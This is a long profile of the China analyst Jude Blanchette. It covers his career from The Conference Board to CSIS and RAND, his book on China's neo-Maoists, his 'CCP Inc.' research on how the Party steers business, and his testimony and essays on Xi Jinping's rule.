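# Jude Blanchette: a career in China analysis, from the Conference Board in Beijing to CSIS and RAND

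## Education, work in Beijing and the book on China's Maoist revival

Jude Blanchette is an American analyst of Chinese politics who mainly studies how the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) think and use their power. He directs the China Research Center at RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation. *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research* (2024) announced him as the centre's first director. He came to RAND from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he led work on China as Freeman Chair.

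### One-party rule and market reform

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949. Analysts call the system a party-state because Party bodies direct the ministries, the courts, the army and many firms. In China Leadership Monitor's *Questions for Jude Blanchette, author of China's New Red Guards*, Blanchette described the Party as an organisation of 91 million members that controls the main parts of the economy, has its own military and can dictate what appears on television. But Gold and Han (2007) observed in *Countries at the Crossroads 2007* that leaders in Beijing had "a very difficult time" getting lower levels of the Party and state to carry out national policy.

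Mao Zedong led the Party until his death in 1976. From 1978 Deng Xiaoping and the leaders after him brought in markets, private business and foreign investment while keeping the Party's monopoly on power. The change was enormous, but much of it was slow. Until 1988 the law barred private firms from hiring more than eight workers, and the Party's leader formally proposed letting business owners join only in 2001. The Economist's *Inside the neo-Maoist movement in China* opens with the odd result, a country of stockmarkets and billionaires under a party that still calls itself Communist.

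To carry out reform, the Party's leaders had to drop much of what Mao stood for, yet he had founded the state they governed, and a full accounting of the deaths under his rule would have damaged their own claim to govern. They settled the matter in a formal resolution on Party history, which held that Mao's "merits are primary and his errors secondary". Peter Neville-Hadley (2019), reviewing *China's New Red Guards* for the South China Morning Post, called this "a great fudge". It allowed both liberals to cite Mao's errors and people who disliked the market reforms to cite his merits, and Blanchette's book is mostly about the second group.

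### From Loyola to Beijing

Blanchette has a bachelor's degree in economics from Loyola University Maryland and a master's in modern Chinese studies from Oxford. His published biographies contain no account of what first drew him to China.

An early biography, the Foundation for Economic Education's *Jude Blanchette*, includes several details that later ones leave out. He studied Mandarin at the Beijing Institute of Technology, held a research fellowship at the foundation, worked as a research assistant at the Cato Institute and reported from China as a special correspondent for the Christian Science Monitor, an American newspaper. In January 2009 he joined the Atlas Network, where he dealt with think tanks in Asia while living in Shanghai. The foundation, Cato and Atlas all promote free markets, an unexpected background for the author of a patient book about people who believe that markets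 ruined China. That contrast is easy to overstate, since Neville-Hadley, for one, found that Blanchette took no side in the quarrels he described.

According to his biography at Cato Unbound, a Cato Institute online magazine, Blanchette worked in Beijing and Shanghai for a media company and a research foundation, both unnamed. He then became assistant director of the 21st Century China Center (at the time a "program") at the University of California, San Diego, and after that he went to Beijing for The Conference Board.

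The Conference Board is a business membership organisation, founded in 1916, that companies join for research and for meetings with their peers. Its China Center for Economics and Business serves multinationals that operate in China or depend on it. The center promises members "advance intelligence on economic, policy, and regulatory developments", much of it delivered at meetings with other executives. These include bimonthly discussions among senior executives, meetings three times a year on specific operational problems, and an annual session to debate the economic assumptions for the coming year. *China CEO Council* describes a separate body for the heads of multinationals' Chinese operations. In June 2011 The Conference Board added a council for executives responsible for China but living elsewhere. It offered two full-day meetings and two webcasts a year, by invitation, for annual dues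 of $12,000.

As the China Center's engagement director, Blanchette coordinated the development of programmes and the centre's dealings with its members. He also led its research on the political environment, which, according to The Conference Board's *Jude Blanchette*, concentrated on the Party's workings and their "impact on foreign companies and investors". In a party-state, a change of line among the leaders can change the rules for a foreign factory or bank, so executives had a practical reason to listen to somebody who read Party documents. At CSIS he later developed the business side of this work into the thesis he named "CCP Inc."

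Blanchette was already working on the Maoists when he was the China Center's associate engagement director. During that time, he discussed the movement's history, main figures and treatment in the Chinese media on an undated episode of Sinica, a podcast on current affairs in China.

From Beijing he moved to Crumpton Group, a firm in Arlington, Virginia, that advises companies on geopolitical risk. He led its China practice, which helped clients enter the market, negotiate, judge political risk and plan an exit. According to CNAS's *Jude Blanchette*, he was also an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. The biographies give no years for these moves, but he held the chair at CSIS by August 2019, according to the newsletter Sinocism's *Edited excerpt from China's New Red Guards*.

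### How the left lost its journals and found the internet

Oxford University Press had planned to publish the book in 2018 as *Under the Red Flag*, but it came out in June 2019 as *China's New Red Guards: The Return of Radicalism and the Rebirth of Mao Zedong*. The Red Guards were the young militants of Mao's Cultural Revolution, the decade of purges and mass campaigns that ended with his death.

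Neo-Maoists are activists and intellectuals who defend Mao's legacy and attack market reform from the left. Blanchette said in the South China Morning Post's *The underrated influence of modern neo-Maoists on China's Communist Party* that they interested him because they hated liberalism but also criticised the Party from the left, at a time when most people assumed that economic growth had ended Maoism. "I've always been really fascinated by conspiracy groups," he said. He wanted to write a book "my uncle" could enjoy, so he simplified the movement's many strands, focused on the circle around one website and ended the main account in 2015. He guesses, with little data, that there are tens of thousands of committed neo-Maoists, and thinks the Party worries more about the larger group of sympathisers.

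Blanchette's account begins well before anyone used the label. One of its central figures, the economist Han Deqiang, was seventeen in 1984 when he read the Party decision that redefined China's economy as a "planned socialist commodity economy". "Commodity" was a polite word for "market", and Han was devastated. He wondered why the revolutionaries had bothered to fight a guerrilla war if material incentives were to govern China. In 1991 he wrote a long article called "Where Is China Going?" and mailed it to every provincial Party leader in the country.

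Older and better connected people shared his alarm. From late 1995 a series of anonymous tracts, known as "10,000-word manifestos", circulated among intellectuals and Party members. The first was rumoured to be by Deng Liqun, a former propaganda chief who had turned against reform, or one of his associates. It argued that state firms were the core of China's economic stability and that corrupt officials and capitalists were draining them. The second, reportedly by a Marxist economist at People's University in Beijing, warned of "peaceful evolution", meaning the slow overthrow of the regime through trade and culture. In 1996 the government announced that it would keep the strategically important state companies and give up many smaller ones. Tens of millions of workers would lose their livelihoods, which made complaints about socialist theory relevant to people's lives. Two more manifestos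 followed around the time of Deng Xiaoping's death in early 1997.

The left lost the next two fights. In *Collision*, published in January 2000, Han attacked China's plan to join the World Trade Organization as a surrender to a US-dominated trading system. China joined in late 2001. Meanwhile Jiang Zemin, the Party's general secretary, proposed to admit private entrepreneurs to the Party, and two small but influential journals, *Pursuit of Truth* and *Midstream*, fiercely opposed the idea. Zhang Dejiang, who later served with Xi Jinping on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, also wrote that entrepreneurs "cannot join the Party". Deng Liqun and sixteen other former officials demanded in an open letter that Jiang carry out self-criticism. Jiang closed both journals.

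On the podcast that accompanied The China Project's *Jude Blanchette on neo-Maoists and China's new Red Guard*, Blanchette explained that the closed journals had been almost the only outlets left to conservative intellectuals. He thought they would have found it very hard to rebuild a movement without the internet, which gave them a public forum they had never had in print. A leader who wanted to bury the old left had therefore helped push it towards a much larger audience. Utopia, the website at the centre of Blanchette's book, started in 2003 together with a Beijing bookshop. Other sites, such as Maoflag, drew on the same mixture of economic grievance and nostalgia.

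It had real effects there. A few intellectuals stirred up public fury by alleging corruption in the sale of state firms, and the government responded by banning managers from buying out the firms they ran. Neo-Maoists also called for the dismissal of Premier Wen Jiabao for "grave errors and crimes", which few liberal critics could have done without severe consequences. Carrying Mao's portrait gave them some protection. One grassroots activist asked Blanchette how anyone could attack a person "holding high the banner of Mao". Timothy Cheek, a historian of China at the University of British Columbia, compared them in the South China Morning Post to liberation theologians confronting a corrupt papacy.

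### Bo Xilai

In Blanchette's account, the neo-Maoist movement became a danger to the leadership when it gathered behind Bo Xilai, the ambitious Party chief of Chongqing. Bo promoted "red culture" and tighter state control in the huge southwestern city. As Hu Jintao's presidency wound down in the years before 2012, neo-Maoists rallied behind Bo, and a collection of activists began to look like a political force. Wen Jiabao warned publicly about the Cultural Revolution, and Blanchette believes he was targeting Bo and the neo-Maoists.

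The crackdown that came with Bo's fall took down Utopia's website, but the site was back six months later. In 2013, a court sentenced Bo to life in prison for corruption and abuse of power.

From episodes like this, Blanchette concludes that the Party fears leftist critics more than constitutional democrats such as the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo. "It's more afraid of people who outflank it from the left," he told Sinica. That claim is hard to reconcile with how the Party treated the two camps. Liu died in detention, while people who had demanded the premier's head were running a website again within half a year. The activist's remark about Mao's banner partly explains the difference, since leaders may fear a group and still find it awkward to jail. But the timing of the crackdown suggests a narrower fear than the one Blanchette describes. The authorities tolerated leftist agitation for years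 and cracked down when leftists aligned themselves with a rival who had a power base.

### Two factions, both quiet

Neo-Maoists disagree with one another about nearly everything, including how to view the current leadership. Blanchette uses a scheme from the Chinese writer Chen Ziming to sort them into two groups.

The elite faction (*baohuang pai*, roughly "protectors of the emperor") defends the existing order. Its members may complain about particular policies, but they approve of the direction Xi, the Party's leader since 2012, is taking the country. They want national wealth and power, and think rivalry with the United States calls for a strong leader and a united people. The activist faction (*zaofan pai*, "rebels") believes that capitalism and bureaucracy have thoroughly corrupted the Party, as Mao warned they would. It is strongest in cities badly damaged by the state-sector restructuring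 of the 1990s. To the extent that it has a programme, it wants to abolish private property and radically redistribute wealth.

Blanchette told China Leadership Monitor that the controls had hit neo-Maoists and liberals alike, and that no group, however supportive of Xi, kept the autonomy it had enjoyed four or five years earlier. Neo-Maoists had once held street marches and denunciation meetings in the style of the Cultural Revolution, but by 2019 he considered both unthinkable. On this reading, Xi would not allow independent organisation of any kind, because even a group that praised him could later use its members, meeting place and mailing list for other purposes.

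Rebels still fared worse. From about 2018, the authorities detained Maoist and Marxist students from leading universities who had gone to support migrant workers, even though this was broadly in line with the Party's founding doctrine. Blanchette writes in the book that the CCP has "little tolerance for actual socialists".

The South China Morning Post instead emphasized how much better neo-Maoists had fared under Xi than women's groups, religious groups or Uyghurs. The two accounts are compatible because neo-Maoists could still harass liberals online and denounce "historical nihilism", the Party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. The journalist Yang Jisheng spent decades compiling the death toll of the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, and neo-Maoist writers tried to cut his figures by nine tenths, although the Party itself had long admitted to a far higher number than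 theirs. Such work makes the censors' job easier. Blanchette noted that it reinforces the course of Chinese politics, which the same people had challenged a decade earlier.

### Is Xi a leftist?

Xi quotes Marx and Mao, favours state firms and demands ideological discipline, which raises the question of whether the neo-Maoists' ideas prevailed even as their movement shrank. Blanchette's answer has two parts that are in tension.

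He finds little in the content of Xi's politics that is "genuinely 'leftist'". In his view, Xi's leftism is a state-nationalist kind that no democratic socialist would recognise. Once the CCP decided it was a governing party rather than a revolutionary one, it aimed to keep the regime stable and stopped pursuing communism in practice. He cites the detained students as evidence.

Blanchette has "no doubt", however, that Xi considers himself a leftist through and through. He bases this on internal speeches, later published in Party journals such as *Qiushi*, in which leaders talk to one another in language that Mao or even Stalin would have known. "This isn't a façade, even if it might be a sham," he said. Xi's beliefs matter because a leader who believes his own doctrine will act differently from one who merely recites it. But the evidence is weaker than "no doubt" implies, because the Party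 chooses which internal speeches to publish, and a speech to several hundred officials is also a performance. The speeches show that the vocabulary is not solely for foreigners or the masses, but they don't establish that Xi believes it in the way Blanchette thinks he does.

Blanchette drew on economics, his first subject, to describe how Xi governs. He compared Xi to Adam Smith's "man of system", who imagines that he can arrange the members of a society like pieces on a chessboard.

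### What reviewers made of it

Debate over *China's New Red Guards* has mostly been about how far the neo-Maoists succeeded. The publisher's summary credits Blanchette with the view that China is undergoing "a full-fledged Maoist revival". The New York Journal of Books reviewer similarly wrote that Blanchette believes Xi "has sided with the neo-Maoists". Yet Blanchette told China Leadership Monitor that the "once potent left-flank has all but disappeared".

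Andrew Batson, who writes on the Chinese economy, responded to the book in *Who won the battle of ideas in China?* (2020). He called it a "lively intellectual history" full of little-known material, and valued it for refuting the idea that the Chinese had agreed to stop asking political questions in return for prosperity. But he worried about the shape of its story, which runs from despair in the 1990s to apparent triumph in the 2010s, often from the neo-Maoists' own point of view. Near the end, the nationalist writer Wang Xiaodong announces "We won." Batson objected that Wang is not really a neo-Maoist, that the censors still go after people who are, and that Xi kept opening the stock markets to foreign money. In his view, Xi controls the neo-Maoists, not the other way around.

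Batson also suggested another possible winner, Wang Huning, a theorist of strong central authority. Wang reportedly helped Jiang draft the policy that let capitalists into the Party, and he now sits on the Politburo Standing Committee. A book about thinkers like him could also end with "we won." In a January 2013 speech, Xi said that nobody could use the Mao era to discredit the reform era, or the reverse, a rule that restricted the left as well as the liberals.

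Batson granted that Blanchette says early in the book that the government uses neo-Maoists as attack dogs and silences them when it pleases. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about emphasis, and Batson has the stronger case, because the subtitle and last chapters leave the impression of a victory that Blanchette does not claim for the movement. They differ a little more on how much public debate remains. Batson no longer saw a serious battle of ideas in the open, whereas Blanchette stressed in a 2019 interview for the National Committee on United States–China Relations that diverse political thought had survived despite the tightening.

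Press reviewers liked the reporting. Blanchette had met many of his subjects, both reformers and Maoists, and had befriended some of the Maoists. In a June feature, the South China Morning Post called the book "hugely valuable" but would have preferred a tighter focus on one or two characters and a broader view of Chinese society's struggle for more political voices. Neville-Hadley gave the book four stars out of five. He found it brisk but a little repetitive, which he attributed to reformers and Maoists having repeated much the same arguments since Mao's death.

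His more serious complaint was that the book has no concluding chapter and no forecast. He suspected that the failed predictions Blanchette quotes had taught him caution, including those of the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof, who had expected Xi to loosen political controls. The omission leaves readers to work out for themselves how much a movement that Xi defeated matters to his politics. Blanchette came nearer to an answer in China Leadership Monitor, where he wrote that the limits of Xi's chessboard view were "increasingly on display" and asked how long Xi could go on pushing the country his way before he relented, and how much harm that would do.

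## The CSIS years: how the Party steers Chinese business

CSIS was founded in 1962 and works mainly on national security. It takes no policy positions, so the arguments Blanchette made there are his and his co-authors'. Houghton "Buck" Freeman founded the Freeman Chair in 1994, according to CSIS's *Freeman Chair in China Studies*. However, CSIS (2026) dated it to the late 1990s when it named the former ambassador Edgard Kagan to the post. An earlier holder, Christopher Johnson, came from the Central Intelligence Agency, and CSIS (2012) announced that he would "guide the substantive direction" of its China work.

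Blanchette had the job by August 2019 and kept it until late 2024. He recorded a podcast episode called "The Exit Interview" that November, and RAND announced his appointment on 5 December. The programme produces reports, holds public events and runs Interpret: China, which translates Chinese primary sources and publishes analysis of them.

### Pekingology

He also hosted *Pekingology*, a podcast on which he interviewed scholars about their recent books and papers. In the first episode, *Communists Constructing Capitalism*, he spoke with Julian Gruin of the University of Amsterdam about the Party's hold over finance. His guest on another episode, *Picking Losers*, was David Bulman of Johns Hopkins University, who had co-written a paper on how officials' career incentives undermine industrial policy in Chinese cities.

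Blanchette interviewed Andrew Batson, who had reviewed *China's New Red Guards*, in December 2023, and Batson published the transcript as *China's moment of flux* (2024). Blanchette asked him which of his beliefs about China he now doubted, and admitted that he had no clear answer himself about how growth relates to political stability. Batson was most sure that China is a Leninist system, by which he meant that Party officials exist to mobilise society towards goals the leaders set. Leaders who see their job this way are not inclined to accept whatever the market produces, so they keep state firms and find uses for them.

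Blanchette replied with the philosopher Michael Oakeshott's term "teleocracy", meaning a state organised around a purpose. More crudely, he compared the Party to a shark, which dies if it stops moving forward. He said that without a steady supply of plans and objectives, "Cadres wouldn't know what to do."

### From "China Inc." to "CCP Inc."

Three years earlier, in *From "China Inc." to "CCP Inc."*, published in China Leadership Monitor in December 2020, he had tried to explain how such a party directs an economy full of markets and private firms. The paper is about state capitalism, an economy with markets and profits in which the state owns or steers much of business.

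The older name for this system, "China Inc.", spread after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and especially after the Chinese oil company CNOOC failed to buy the American firm Unocal in 2005. People used it to mean a core of state-owned "national champions" that worked with planners in Beijing, and with money from state banks, to dominate basic industries such as steel and energy. Beijing had built these companies by merging large state firms into conglomerates as it gave up smaller ones in the 1990s, a policy it formalised in 1999 as "grasp the big, release the small". Planners admired the scale of South Korea's and Japan's business groups, but they kept lending in the hands of the big state banks instead of letting each group have its own bank at the centre, as the Japanese did.

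The phrase fit poorly because the giants did not behave like one company. In 2005 The Economist found ministries fighting one another across Chinese industry and concluded that fears of a commercial arm of the state were overdone. Blanchette agrees that the disorder was real but argues that the sceptics stopped looking and so missed what Beijing did to fix it.

He dates the repair mostly to Xi's rule, says it sped up in 2015–16, and calls the result CCP Inc. It includes private and part-private companies as well as state ones, in industries from rare earths to financial technology. He describes it as closer to an ecosystem than to a formal network. Many of its firms pursue their own aims, some of which conflict with Beijing's, but outsiders can no longer tell where the Party's influence ends and a firm's autonomy begins.

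### How an instruction reaches a firm

The Party steers companies most directly through its own organisations inside them. State firms had Party secretaries long before Xi, but since the 1980s the rules had ranked the chief executive above the secretary. In October 2016 Xi told a meeting on state firms that their Party organisations should play a "leading core role". In January 2017 the regulator instructed centrally controlled firms to write Party building into their articles of association, the rules that govern a company. That October the Party amended its constitution so that Party committees in state firms would "discuss and decide on major issues". Naughton and Boland (2023) write in *CCP Inc.: The Reshaping of China's State Capitalist System* that the committee now overshadows the board, and that the Party secretary routinely chairs the board as well.

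The campaign then spread to private companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Blanchette offers less evidence for this part: he says that implementation is "far from universal" and that oversight has increased in both quantity and quality, but he gives no count of firms and no example of a decision that a Party committee changed. He adds that Beijing believes a Party presence makes it safe to give firms more freedom in the market, with government ministries playing a smaller role.

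The Party also steers business less visibly, through ownership. SASAC, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, has overseen the state's companies since 2003. It used to check each company's output and performance, but this became unworkable as the groups expanded. Blanchette cites an estimate that China's 100 largest conglomerates contained an average of 500 firms each in 1995 and more than 15,000 in 2015.

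In 2013 the leadership therefore decided to move from "managing enterprises" to "managing capital". It set up investment companies between SASAC and the businesses, starting with ten central ones and more than a hundred local ones. SASAC gives a directive to an investment company, which passes it on to the operating firm by voting its shares or through its board seats. Formally, the investment company is exercising ordinary shareholder rights. Because state investors can also buy into private firms, these directives can reach businesses the state never owned.

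The state uses government guidance funds, which put public money into favoured industries, mainly to choose which firms grow rather than to direct existing ones. State investors direct trillions of renminbi through these funds and similar vehicles. The best-known example, a national fund for computer chips, opened in 2014. Most of the others concentrate on industries in the "Made in China 2025" plan, such as biotechnology, electric vehicles and new materials. In Blanchette's account, planners behave like venture capitalists, expecting most investments to fail but making enough of them that some will succeed. He acknowledges the waste and overcapacity this causes, and points to a large chip company that had defaulted on its debts the month before he wrote.

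China's state firms have become fewer and larger. Mergers cut the number under central control from 189 in 2003 to 96 in 2020. A 2015 merger created the world's largest train builder.

### COSCO and the port of Piraeus

Blanchette's example is COSCO, a state shipping group with more than 300 subsidiaries, some 1,200 ships and about $100 billion in assets. When COSCO wanted 20 new ships in 2017, nine other central state firms bought more than $1 billion of its shares, at SASAC's direction, to pay for them. COSCO also has close to 100 alliances with other state firms and exchanges executives with them. Its president used to run China Merchants Group, whose chairman was once COSCO's vice chairman.

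COSCO's Hong Kong-listed subsidiary owns most of the port of Piraeus in Greece. Huawei won the contract to replace the port authority's computer network in 2018. Two of China's largest banks got licences to operate in Greece. State Grid, the electricity company, invested $352 million in the Greek grid operator, and in 2019 a COSCO subsidiary bought a rail business that lets it run trains into Europe.

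Banks and suppliers follow a big customer abroad under any economic system, so the cluster in Greece could have formed without anyone in Beijing arranging it. The share sale is much harder to explain that way, because a regulator told nine companies to finance a tenth company. Most of COSCO's foreign competitors have no one who can do that for them.

### A debate, then a research project

In March 2021 Blanchette and his CSIS colleague Scott Kennedy held a two-day workshop on the subject. The essays appeared that October as Kennedy and Blanchette's *Chinese State Capitalism* (2021), with support from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. By then Beijing had hit its own technology companies with antitrust fines and new rules on data and foreign listings. Blanchette's introduction treats this crackdown as a puzzle. China's leaders would not have needed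 it if every Chinese firm were an arm of the Party, yet a few announcements were enough to make whole industries comply.

Not all of his contributors accepted that anything new had happened. Wendy Leutert and Sarah Eaton found Xi's approach to state firms "surprisingly consistent" with that of his predecessor, Hu Jintao. Arthur Kroeber doubted that "state capitalism" was the right term. Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, agreed that the change was drastic but dated its turning point to 2005–07, well before Xi took power. Government revenue had climbed from 10.2 per cent of GDP in 1995 to 16.9 per cent in 2005, which gave planners money to spend on their ideas for the first time in years. In December 2006 SASAC's head named seven sectors, including oil, telecommunications and shipping, over which the state would keep absolute control. Blanchette's introduction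 dates the break to 2012. That date fits the growth of the Party's authority inside firms well, but much of the desire to steer business was already there when Xi took power.

CSIS's *CCP Inc.* describes the larger project as an attempt to map the capital the Party controls or directs around the world. The project produced five case studies and a closing report. Blanchette co-wrote the studies of Guinea (June 2022) and Greece (October 2022). Andrew Polk, who also co-wrote the Greece study, wrote the one on Portugal, and other colleagues covered Malaysia and Argentina. Briana Boland, a research associate in the programme, worked on every case study except Portugal.

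### Bauxite and iron ore in Guinea

*CCP Inc. in West Africa* (Boland, Maranto and Blanchette, 2022) follows a group of companies called the SMB-Winning Consortium. The group began mining bauxite, the ore of aluminium, in Guinea in 2014, the year Indonesia banned bauxite exports. Guinea went on to supply more than half of China's bauxite imports.

The consortium looks private and international. One of its main shareholders, Hongqiao, is the world's largest aluminium producer. The founder's family owns about 70 per cent of Hongqiao, about 19 per cent is publicly traded, and subsidiaries of CITIC, a state financial conglomerate, hold the rest. Another shareholder, Winning, is a shipping firm registered in Singapore. A port company owned by Shandong province handles the sea route but holds no shares. Boland and colleagues also count the fact that Hongqiao's founder and his son joined the Party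 as a tie to the state, but this is weak evidence because so many people are members. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese finance abroad, lists Hongqiao as state-owned, which is wrong in terms of shareholding but shows how hard such a firm is to classify.

In 2017 the state-owned Industrial and Commercial Bank of China agreed to lend Guinea's government $20 billion over 20 years, nearly twice the country's GDP, to be repaid from mining revenue. The agreement included bauxite concessions for three Chinese state firms. SMB-Winning was not one of them, but the next year it signed three contracts with the government, for a railway, more land to mine and a refinery. Three Chinese state firms built the railway, and the consortium announced that the line would also serve Chinalco, a state-owned rival of Hongqiao that had gained a concession under the loan agreement. Boland and colleagues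 read this as the cooperation that CCP Inc. makes possible between competitors. They may be right, but the consortium also had a commercial reason to take on a second customer for its railway.

The iron ore at Simandou, in the east of the country, is a better test because the commercial case for mining it is so poor. The site needs a $15 billion railway across Guinea and deep-water port. Its ore could cost $35–40 a ton to produce, against $15–20 in Australia. SMB-Winning won the northern half in 2019 over an Australian company that reportedly offered $9 billion but would not promise the railway. China had a political reason to want the mine, since about 60 per cent of its imported iron ore came from Australia and relations between the two countries were bad. In 2020, according to press reports that Boland and colleagues cite, the state steelmaker Baowu planned to invest $6 billion, including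 $1.5 billion for the consortium's half, and SASAC was talking to state firms about the construction. But a source told the Chinese magazine Caixin that state lenders were not interested because China already had too much steelmaking capacity.

China's state institutions apparently disagreed about the Simandou mine, even though it served a national goal. Boland and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to separate commercial motives from Beijing's influence, and that Simandou may end up showing the limits of state support. They also thought the 2021 coup against President Alpha Condé might make Beijing warier of relying on Guinea. Beijing has not given up on the country, though. Xi sent a special envoy when the coup's leader took office as elected president in January 2026, the Atlantic Council reported.

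### The closing report

In the last report, Naughton and Boland describe CCP Inc. as a hierarchy that the leadership designed to coordinate firms, whereas Blanchette had described a loose ecosystem. They admit that nobody can observe its inner workings and that there is no straightforward way to prove Beijing uses it as they believe, but they consider the case studies, taken together, sufficient evidence.

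The Chinese state tightly controlled China's space activity in Argentina, while private firms often took the lead in Malaysian telecommunications and Portuguese finance. Companies also influenced the state. State Grid lobbied China's leaders for its own scheme to link national power grids, which became policy only once they adopted it. Naughton and Boland acknowledge that their sample is biased. They needed cases with plenty of press coverage, which tended to exclude both well-run states that manage Chinese investors carefully and the most indebted states, such as Pakistan.

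They wrote that CCP Inc. was "not a seamless, well-oiled machine" and predicted that it would become more troubled over the next few years, because Xi kept changing the rules and foreign governments had begun to push back.

### Ambition or fear

The main alternative account starts with why the Party built all this. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, in *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), trace the change to a leadership that felt threatened at home and abroad, and grew more anxious after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The leadership came to put political control over firms ahead of fast growth. Their "party-state capitalism" is marked by the Party's greater authority inside firms, through governance and state finance, and by political "red lines" that business people must not cross.

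They borrow the idea of a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes others feel less safe. The Party tightens its hold on companies to secure its own rule. Foreign governments see companies that might act for a rival state and respond with investment reviews and restrictions. Beijing takes these measures as proof that the threat was real and tightens its control further.

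The two accounts barely differ on how the Party steers business. Blanchette's paper draws on earlier work by all three scholars, and he later had Kellee Tsai on Pekingology to discuss the article. However, Pearson and colleagues limit their claim to large companies in strategic sectors or with technology that has military uses, and say that the change affects small and medium firms less. Blanchette wrote that the line between state and private had blurred "to the point of irrelevancy", which is too strong for small firms outside strategic sectors.

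They differ more on motive. CCP Inc. mostly describes ambition, with leaders building tools to get the technology, resources and national power they want. Blanchette also allows for fear, and ends his paper by saying that the Party's innovations often come from a dread of losing power. Naughton and Boland call the choice between insecurity and ambition "to some extent an unanswerable question". It still matters in practice, because foreign restrictions raise the system's costs either way, but if fear drives the system, they also add to that fear.

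The treatment of private firms since 2020 favours Pearson and colleagues' account. A leadership worried about independent centres of wealth had an obvious reason to hobble some of China's most successful technology companies, Alibaba among them, while one bent only on technological power would have had little. Naughton and Boland found that the Party had tacitly restrained itself in dealing with private business until 2021, and that the policies it then introduced stayed in place with only minor adjustments. When the new premier, Li Qiang, spoke warmly of the private sector in 2023, many people in China thought the old days were returning. Batson told Blanchette that they were wrong and would keep misreading such signals.

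Meg Rithmire was still describing the same dilemma in *Party-State Capitalism*, a 2025 podcast with Isaac Kardon of the Carnegie Endowment. The Party finds markets useful for governing, but its leaders cannot tolerate the instability markets produce, so they keep seeking political control over the entrepreneurs they depend on.

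## The CSIS years: Xi Jinping's rule, the succession and Taiwan

Xi's hold over private business is part of a larger change, which Blanchette described to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission before he joined CSIS. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects American national security. Blanchette, then at Crumpton Group, spoke on the first panel of its hearing *What Keeps Xi Up at Night* (2019), held on 7 February.

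Deng Xiaoping had wanted the Party to act like a company's board and the State Council, China's cabinet, to act like its executives. Blanchette (2019), in *Testimony prepared for U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described how Xi had reversed this. In March 2018 the Party's propaganda department took direct charge of the news media, its personnel department took over the civil service, and a new supervisory commission gave the Party power over every public official. Blanchette called these changes the most significant overhaul of the political system since 1982.

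Blanchette granted that Xi had inherited serious problems. Younger members were joining the Party to help their careers, corruption was rampant, and local officials often ignored Beijing. But he thought Xi's response would make government more secretive and more prone to error, because the people who had once supervised policy now made it, and they answered to Xi alone. His only recommendation was that Washington fund Chinese-language teaching at every level from school to professional training, which it had largely left to Beijing's Confucius Institutes.

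### A race to 2035

Blanchette testified again on 15 April 2021. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Blanchette (2021) described Beijing as engaged in "a decade-long sprint, not a hundred-year marathon". He noted that officials now cared much more about their many targets for 2035 than about the distant goals for 2049. The written statement is misdated 2020, but the commission's agenda, *An Assessment of the CCP's Economic Ambitions, Plans, and Metrics of Success* (2021), gives the later date, and the statement cites a paper from March 2021.

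He developed the idea in *Xi's Gamble*, an essay in the July/August 2021 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. In his view, Xi is in a hurry because he sees a window of ten to 15 years in which China can profit from changes in the world and fix its own problems before they become fatal. Most observers attributed Xi's haste either to his ambition to remake the world order or to his anxiety about a regime under strain, but Blanchette thought neither explained the urgency.

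The opportunities come from Western decline and new technology. Chinese leaders took the 2008 financial crisis, Brexit and Donald Trump's election as signs that American power was fading, but they could not be sure this would continue. Xi also believes that whoever leads in fields such as artificial intelligence and robotics will gain a lasting advantage.

The pressures come from an ageing population and a slowing economy. The government expected nearly a third of the population to be over 60 by 2033. Growth had fallen from 14 per cent in 2007 to the mid-single digits. The old ways of raising productivity were running out, since most able-bodied workers had already left the countryside and more high-speed rail would add little. Xi will be 82 in 2035.

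Blanchette's third explanation is less distinct than he suggests, because it combines the other two, that Xi is ambitious and that he is anxious, and adds a deadline. The deadline is the valuable part, but he infers it from Xi's pace and the 2035 targets, and quotes no speech in which Xi names one.

If Xi wins the race, China escapes the "middle-income trap", in which countries stop catching up with rich ones, and helps design a world with several centres of power. Most of the dangers Blanchette lists are Xi's own doing. Party control holds back the private firms that China needs for innovation, and loyalty tests drive out competence. National security is defined so broadly that officials in quiet districts warn of terrorism and "Christian infiltration", and aggressive diplomacy isolates the country. Nobody dares tell Xi any of this, so Blanchette ends by suggesting that Xi "may be the biggest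 obstacle" to China's success.

He had told the commission about a more specific worry, that Xi was using technology as a substitute for reforming institutions. He expected money to go into increasingly unlikely breakthroughs and some of it to disappear, as it had in a huge fraud at a Wuhan chip company. Even success would carry risks, because China would need automation to avoid a labor shortage as a wave of workers retired, but too much would threaten hundreds of millions of manual jobs.

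He advised the United States to run its own ten-year sprint, about two presidential terms, because a vague "long-term strategy" lets politicians put off hard choices. His five priorities were infrastructure, immigration, institutions, industrial policy and investment, which included a sovereign wealth fund. He and Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution later returned to the need for American renewal in "Know Your Rival, Know Yourself".

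Parts of the essay became outdated sooner than Blanchette expected. He made contradictory claims about China's population, writing that it was already shrinking when Xi took office and also that it would peak in 2029. It began to fall in 2022. He admitted that he had first seen Covid-19 as proof of the system's weakness, but by the summer of 2020 Xi had turned it into a source of national pride. In December 2022, after street protests, Beijing abruptly abandoned its Covid controls. Both the delay and the sudden reversal fit Blanchette's warning that one-man rule makes it hard to change course.

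The Asia Society's *Xi the Survivor* directly challenges the gloomier half of the essay, arguing that it is too soon to call Xi's innovations ruinous and that most of his big bets keep his opponents off balance. Blanchette had acknowledged some uncertainty, quoting Barry Naughton's view that Chinese industrial policy was too large and too new for anyone to judge. His confidence that Xi's methods would do harm therefore rests more on what he thinks happens to the advice an unchallenged leader receives than on economic results.

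### Collapse, siege and secret reform

Blanchette was just as critical of American analysts who expected Xi's system to fail soon. In *Getting Chinese politics wrong, with Jude Blanchette*, an episode of The China Project's Sinica, he discussed faulty assumptions that he thought led to bad policy, including "collapsism", "Xi besieged" and the "hidden reformer" fallacy. He also discussed the shortcomings of America's engagement with China. His testimony covers many of the same topics.

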